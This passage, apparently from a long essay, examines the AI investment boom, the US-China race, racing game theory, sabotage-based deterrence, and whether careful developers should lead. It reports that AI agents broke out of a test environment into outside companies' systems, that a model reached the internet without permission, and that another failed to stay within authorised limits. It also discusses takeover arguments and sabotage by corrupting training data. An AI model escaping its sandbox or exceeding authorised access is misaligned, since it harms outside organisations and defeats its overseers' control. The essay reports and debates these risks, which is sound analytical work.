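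Critics also object to circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on that company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic.

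The accounts weaken this objection in Anthropic's case. At the end of the first half of 2026, it still had more than nine-tenths of the money it had raised, so customers had in effect paid most of its compute bills. The better criticism is that the deals concentrate risk. In one deal, known as Big Sky, a company created for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing most of the debt. Broadcom announced another such deal, worth $63 billion, on the day the prospectus came out. Broadcom supplies Anthropic's chips, guarantees loans that pay for them and owns Anthropic shares, so it could lose money on all three if Anthropic's revenue fell short.

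In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the AI boom might end in a bust, as the dot-com boom had. He thought a wider financial crisis was unlikely because companies were not paying for the investment with debt. A year later, borrowing was central to the boom, so his reason no longer held. The Bank of England had also warned in October 2025 that share prices could fall sharply if expectations for AI weakened. By late November 2026 the main American share indices had fallen more than 10% from their peaks. Investors doubted that AI spending, which some estimates put above $1 trillion for the year, would pay off fast enough, according to *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

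Bulls can point to a series of overly pessimistic predictions about revenue. In August 2023 Gary Marcus noted that generative AI was rumoured to be earning hundreds of millions of dollars, and called a thousandfold increase very speculative. Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning several hundred times as much. In late 2025 Anthropic itself expected its first profit in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, but it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and it was running out of compute to sell them.

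David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital made a more careful sceptical argument in June 2024, and it has held up better. He doubled Nvidia's expected annual sales of $150 billion to allow for buildings and power, then doubled the result again so that the companies selling AI services could make a 50% gross margin. That gave $600 billion in revenue needed each year, far more than anyone was earning from AI. Revenue has since grown enormously, but spending has grown too, and the gap remains. The optimists were right that customers would pay for AI, but whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the hardware depends on growth after 2026.

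Marcus now says he doesn't think there is "a chance in hell" that Anthropic will meet its financial projections. Mowshowitz considers them modest and has offered to bet against anyone who thinks they are impossible. Lenders are less confident than he is. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields about 8.5%.

### When investors lose and the assets survive

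Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is the classic case of a useful technology that ruined many of its backers. Parliament approved thousands of miles of track. Share prices peaked in 1845 and had fallen by well over half by 1850, and companies abandoned about a third of the approved mileage. But the lines they built carried passengers and freight for generations, and many are still in use.

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is closer to Amodei's problem. People in the industry said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly thirteenfold a year, a claim WorldCom did much to spread. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T found it was roughly doubling every year. Companies often borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable for the faster rate, and Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing,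 which had reported about $22 billion in assets. Traffic kept growing, and much of the unused fibre eventually carried video and cloud services for companies that hadn't paid to lay it.

An AI bust would leave less of lasting use than the telecoms bust did. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful 15 years later, and better equipment at each end greatly increased how much it could carry. Most chips installed in 2026 will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. If demand arrived five years late, whoever bought the data centres out of bankruptcy would get the buildings, the cooling and the grid connections, but would have to replace most of the chips.

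## Will the leading country gain a lasting advantage?

The eighth premise is that whichever country leads in AI at the decisive moment will gain lasting economic and military power. American developers usually take this to mean that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Their argument depends on four claims: a lead in AI turns into dominance, the lead lasts, China is racing for the same goal, and American restraint would give China the lead.

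### What developers told Washington

In a Washington Post article in July 2024, Sam Altman asked who would control the future of AI and saw only two possibilities. Either the United States and its allies would spread the technology and its benefits, he wrote, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power.

Dario Amodei made a more detailed case in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. He expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get the chips, the United States and its allies would have such systems to themselves for a while. He wasn't sure how long that would last, but he argued that because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable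 advantage". If China did get the chips, he feared it would pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses.

The White House then asked for proposals for its AI Action Plan. In March 2025, OpenAI replied that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked the government to override state AI laws and to protect training on copyrighted text, and said the race would effectively be over without such training. Even if the rivalry with China is real, it can also be a convenient argument in a copyright dispute. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027.

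### Does a lead in AI become power?

Nick Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, suggests how AI might provide one. Its examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, a way to locate hidden nuclear submarines, and a missile shield that stops retaliation. The last two would be especially dangerous because nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to retaliate after a first strike.

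A country with a design for a missile shield would still have to build and test the interceptors, and rivals would probably notice. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs at first and partly because it wasn't willing to use them that way. A country with superintelligence might have more options, but it would also need the factories and the will to act on them.

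Amodei thought that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could take a commanding lead, partly because of its large industrial base. This suggests that factories matter a great deal. If so, an American lead in AI might only offset China's lead in manufacturing.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case against the premise in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that past contests went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, which often wasn't the one that led the most advanced industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding thinks this happened because American firms adopted machine tools across many industries, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical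 engineers. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to use in more of the economy.

People often cite this theory as a reason to expect China to win, since China puts so much effort into adoption. Ding himself is more sceptical. In a 2023 paper he found that China was much weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

His cases unfolded over decades, and all of them depended on people learning to use new machines. AI that could design a production line and train the staff might spread much faster. But military power may still shift slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a study in which Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that AI would quickly bring military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics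 limits how fast AI could produce them.

### How long would a lead last?

At the start of 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models from any country trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Schmidt's October 2026 figure of six months is close to Epoch AI's average for Chinese models.

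These figures compare released models on benchmarks. The true lag could be longer if American companies hold back better models, or if Chinese models do worse in ordinary use than in tests. Amodei said that Claude remained well ahead of V3 at real-world programming.

Whether a lead of about six months matters depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country has a six-month head start in the two cases worked out earlier, where AI does all its own research. When the second country begins, the leader's software is about two and a half times as good. Eleven months later, it is about 50 times as good if progress accelerates (r = 1.39), but less than twice as good if progress slows (r = 0.73). Even a 50-fold lead in software quality doesn't translate directly into military power.

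The calculation also assumes that the second country can't copy the first country's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because AI companies can't reliably stop a determined state from stealing a model. A state that stole one would start from the leader's latest system, though it would still need chips to run many copies. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a model it can access online, which is slower but doesn't require a break-in.

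If a decisive advantage requires a large gap, being first to some level of AI isn't enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid self-improvement also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

### What chip controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, which complied with the rules, but the US government banned its sale to China a year later. It has since loosened some restrictions and tightened others. By November 2026, the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

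The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from building models close to the frontier, but Amodei thinks critics draw the wrong lesson from this. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were legal, some it had probably bought before the US banned them, and the rest had probably been smuggled. Amodei argued that a buyer can hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He therefore thought the controls should be judged by whether China could get millions of chips.

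There is decent evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on advanced chips were. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that year that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. (Their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and American companies would probably have spent more even without controls.)

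A country with far fewer chips can still have models nearly as good as the leader's, because the compute needed to match an existing ability falls so quickly. If it falls 16-fold a year, the highest rate discussed earlier, a developer with a fifth of the leader's training compute would be about seven months behind, and one with a twentieth about 13 months behind. If it falls threefold a year, those lags would be about a year and a half and nearly three years. So even a severe chip shortage may delay a good Chinese model by only months. The shortage would have a larger effect on how many copies of the model China could run, and therefore on how much work they could do.

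Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further controls will only push Chinese companies towards making their own chips. This objection is plausible, but relaxing the controls doesn't seem to stop that effort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably "many years behind".

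On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented advanced chips in data centres abroad. Renting had been an obvious gap, because a developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own.

### Is China racing for AGI?

In the New York Times in August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu wrote that China cared much less about AI that surpasses people and much more about using the technology already available. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI would leave America behind. That same month, China's government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, which lends their view some support.

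William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that China was indeed spreading AI through society faster but had not set AGI aside. They had earlier found that many Chinese scientists doubt large language models alone will lead to AGI, and that China supports other routes, such as systems that are inspired by the brain or that learn through a body. If so, modest spending on language models is weak evidence that China has lost interest in AGI.

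Chinese developers say they want AGI. In 2024, Liang called it DeepSeek's destination. Alibaba's CEO, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and in September he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate aim. But Alibaba's plan that February was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, which is less than Anthropic alone owes for a single year's compute.

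The public evidence that important Chinese companies want AGI is much stronger than the evidence that Beijing is racing to get it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race as AI development driven mainly by the wish to be first. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed such a race. They added that governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models' parameters. This evidence predates 2026, and a government could hide a military programme.

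### When racing is the best choice

The claim that restraint would hand China the lead can be expressed as a game. Each country either races or holds back, and a higher number means a better outcome for that country.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

The usual argument for racing can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Only the order of these numbers matters. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

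Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because speed increases the risk of losing control of AI, of preventive war and of nuclear accidents. They also lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a narrow sense. With their numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore makes racing the better choice. For restraint to be stable, a country must do worse by racing alone than it would if both held back. The last row below adds a penalty for racing alone.

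| | Both hold back | You race alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual argument | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race, unless certain the rival won't |
| Penalty for racing alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Hold back if the rival probably will |

In the last row, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below 50%. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that an agreement would have to penalize racing, which sanctions could do, and make each side more confident that the other is complying, which inspections could do.

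Countries can sometimes sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by playing it repeatedly, since a country that cheats can expect the others to punish it later. But if the winner of an AI race gains complete control, the others can no longer punish it. Countries that believe a lead will be decisive will therefore find it harder to cooperate, even if they are wrong.

If a race between two countries were likely enough to end in catastrophe, joining it would be worse than losing, and a country that understood this would hold back even if its rival did not. Governments may not reason that way. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind, and they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million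 chance of igniting the atmosphere.

The game also leaves out partial restraint. A country seven months ahead could pause for three months and still lead, but it would almost certainly lose the lead if it paused for two years, unless its rival stopped too. A pause might also slow a rival that learns from the leader's models. And the United States could slow its own developers while keeping chip controls on China.

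### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a race for dominance and a voluntary moratorium. They expect countries to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds, because the rival could use the technology to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

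Rival countries could start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or tamper with the chips so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building the data centre underground wouldn't help much, according to the paper, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies or hackers could still get in. The paper argues that the threat of such attacks would deter any country from trying to gain a lasting advantage. It therefore opposes a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024.

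Like nuclear deterrence, the arrangement would need maintenance. The paper recommends that countries agree on how attacks would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that no country attacks a data centre that only runs ordinary services such as customer-service chatbots.

A country can detect a missile launch, but it can't easily see how close a training run is to superintelligence. That makes the threshold for an attack vague, and a mistaken attack could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several more problems:

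- *Algorithms are hard to sabotage.* Better methods and chips would eventually let developers do without giant data centres, so attacks could delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.
- *Cyberdefences may improve.* AI could find and fix the weaknesses that saboteurs rely on, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.
- *Everyone has to believe in it.* A government that doesn't think superintelligence is near, or doesn't think its rivals would attack, won't be deterred.

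Finally, the paper claims that MAIM describes the present situation. But OpenAI and Anthropic openly say they hope to automate AI research, and they would presumably be quieter about it if they expected sabotage.

The paper also dismisses a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it. But a country would also need to know whether its rival is secretly training a dangerous model before it could decide what to sabotage. If spies and inspectors can learn enough to support deterrence, they can probably learn enough to support a treaty. The main difference is that MAIM comes with a threat of force, which, according to the paper, any treaty would also need. In the payoff table, sabotage is one way to penalize a country for racing alone.

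### What Trump and Xi have agreed

President Donald Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks should also help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

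Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the countries to work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

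VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

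Neither the dialogue nor the military understanding limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Beijing objected to the new chip restrictions, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. An incident channel would still be useful whether or not the two countries are racing, because it could keep an accident or a rogue AI agent from being mistaken for an attack. Inspections of each other's largest training runs would do more to make restraint stable, but neither government has announced any. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

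## Will it be built anyway, so that careful developers should lead?

The ninth premise is how developers who think AI could be catastrophic explain why they build it. The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company does.
2. How it turns out depends on who builds it.
3. Our company is more careful than its rivals.
4. A careful company can keep the risks under control as it goes.
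5. So our company should be at the front.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society. It also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to help it, if that rival came close to building AGI first.

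After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders made a similar case. The company's 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety" gave the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

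### Could anyone hold it back?

Amodei thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped building it, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is worth so much and nobody could enforce a ban.

But people have held back valuable technologies before. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed many of them in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. Biologists voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the next year.

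Most of these technologies are easier to restrain than AI. Human cloning, for example, wouldn't make a company rich or help an army. Weapons are a closer comparison, and efforts to restrain them have had mixed results. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

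AI is easier to restrain than biological weapons in one respect, because it depends on equipment that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Amodei's plan relies on this, since he wants chip controls to give democracies a few years' lead to build AI more carefully. If these controls would work, outsiders can delay even a determined state by years. That leaves his claim that nobody could slow *everyone* at once, which is about politics and has little to do with how simple the recipe for AI is.

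Chip controls can't hold AI back indefinitely. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, then after five years matching Grok 4 would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Many more groups could afford it by then. So it's quite possible both that someone will eventually build powerful AI and that a few companies and governments could still speed it up or delay it by years.

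### When joining makes things safer

Even if AI is inevitable, a careful company can make things worse by joining the race. Suppose a rival would otherwise build powerful AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The careful company would run a 12% risk, and joining gives it an even chance of building powerful AI first. If joining changes nothing else, the average risk falls to 16%.

But another strong competitor also leaves everyone less time for safety work, which raises every developer's risk. However, rivals may copy the newcomer's safety practices. The last column below assumes that this cuts their risk by a fifth.

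| How much the added speed raises every risk | Average risk if rivals copy nothing | Average risk if rivals become a fifth safer |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16% | 14% |
| By a quarter | 20% | 17.5% |
| By half | 24% | 21% |

If rivals copy nothing, joining lowers the risk only when

(1 + s) × (1 − pc) < 1

Here p is the company's chance of getting there first, c is the share by which its care cuts the risk, and s is the share by which the added speed raises it. In the example, joining stops helping once s reaches 25%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a company can be sincere about safety and much more careful than its rivals, and still do harm by competing.

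In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think will please Anthropic.

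Amodei says a leading company has more power to pull others up, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that aren't ahead. This weakens the last step of the argument, that careful developers should lead, because a company could stay slightly behind the frontier, accelerate the field less and still set an example.

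Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research rather than releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The episode shows that a company can hold back a model, but that a rival may soon release something similar.

The history of the laboratories suggests that the added speed is large. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google to lead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI, which he also presented as a safer alternative. Each group thought the existing leaders weren't good enough, and as a result more companies are competing. At most one of them can be the most careful, so most of those who relied on the argument must have been wrong about their own company.

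### Does the careful company stay careful?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

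That reasoning is coherent, and a promise isn't worth much if the company will break it under pressure. But Anthropic gave up one of the main things that had made it more careful than its rivals because it believed they would build AI anyway. Any rival can use the same excuse. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If every company's caution depends on what the least cautious one does, it matters much less which of them leads.

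Other evidence points the opposite way. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, safety and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, though Mowshowitz says neither has given them the full "employee-like" access it promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

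### Can anyone manage the risks?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think it makes no difference who leads. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book, argues that developers can't choose an AI system's goals because they train it rather than design it piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour, and while a system is weak, many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. A superintelligence, they argue, would almost certainly want something that leaves no room for people, and it could stop anyone from correcting the mistake. They want an international ban, enforced by monitoring advanced chips.

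If they are right, c is zero in the inequality above, because care doesn't reduce the risk. Joining then can't help, however little speed it adds. The case for careful developers therefore holds only if the danger is both serious and reducible through good work. Amodei says he came to see the danger this way early in his career, and decided that people who compared building AI to rolling dice had misunderstood the problem.

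*The Adolescence of Technology* accuses the pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. It says one of their hidden assumptions is that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete focus. Anthropic's researchers instead find that models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to select among these. The essay still takes a weaker version of the worry seriously, because a capable system that is hard to control could become dangerous in many ways, for instance by taking a moral idea to a murderous extreme.

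One critic in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replies that the pessimists argued at length that AI systems would be single-minded, so this is a conclusion, not a hidden assumption. The critic adds that a system can have complicated goals and still behave ruthlessly.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, takes a position between the two. He told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. All the evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects an abrupt change when models surpass the people supervising them.

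He gave an example from DeepMind, where his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. It did so fairly well, but when they trained it to write poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems. They could go back and fix Sparrow, but after a serious failure in a superintelligent system, there might be nobody able to do that.

Amodei's observations about present models are evidence, but they are weaker evidence if Irving is right about the change. Irving's doubts don't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion either. If nobody can predict how training carries over to much stronger systems, near-certainty that it will go wrong isn't justified.

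Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains how he would find out whether it could.

### The test of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace themselves so that society had time to prepare.

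That month, employees of frontier developers also published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures in a later count. It said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

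According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra days earlier. Cyprus Mail reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, also quit, saying there was no way to oversee the systems at the scale on which companies were training them.

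Four days after Coxon left, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

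This was a large change from January, though he still opposed a halt. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn plenty from current models, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

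Altman agreed with Amodei that developers should pace frontier development, and promised to let evaluators in too. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

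On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The companies also stopped some of their own work:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | The July break-ins |
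| OpenAI, September | Most training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear, but new models came out about two months later | A model got onto the internet without permission |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed in November | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

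These stops refute the claim that competition prevents any company from holding back. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, but the company survived. Anthropic stopped in November without an incident forcing it to.

However, all the stops seem to have been short or partial. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during its delay, though it says it will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. At the recent pace, Epoch's index rises less than two points in six weeks. We can't tell from these stops whether rivals would overtake a company that paused for a year or slow down too.

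*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause the relevant work, tell the others, and have them pause similar work until they had suitable precautions. Nothing like that happened after the July break-ins. One obstacle is competition law, which can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as collusion. Amodei says some forms of coordination will need the government's help for this reason.

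On 30 November he asked for legislation. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if every company had to wait. One would expect this gap from a company that sincerely wants to slow down but fears its rivals, but also from one that wants credit for caution without slowing down much.

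Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety measures improve. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright.

### A coordination problem, or a choice?

Irving thinks the talk of coordination lets the companies off too easily. He told Reed that fewer than ten people, the heads of the laboratories and a few national leaders, could slow AI down if they agreed to. But he said the chief executives don't want to hear this and "only want to do the non-unilateral things". A post on the AI Impacts blog makes the point more rudely, noting that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI endangers humanity and asking what exactly prevents four such powerful people from agreeing to pause, or from calling China's leader.

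The post understates how hard the problem is. Four people can't bind Meta or the Chinese developers, and they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. But Irving is right that a coordination problem doesn't remove each company's own choice. A chief executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" can still decide how much to spend on safety, when to release a model, and how large a lead to give up. The laboratories' pauses in 2026 were choices of this kind. If a company believes that its next model carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, the prospect of losing some customers is a poor reason to train it.

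### The case against slowing down

Other critics think the companies are already too cautious. Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only help China, according to Cyprus Mail. His claim about China is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone, which Amodei doesn't propose. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants cooperation on safety while still trying to deny China chips.

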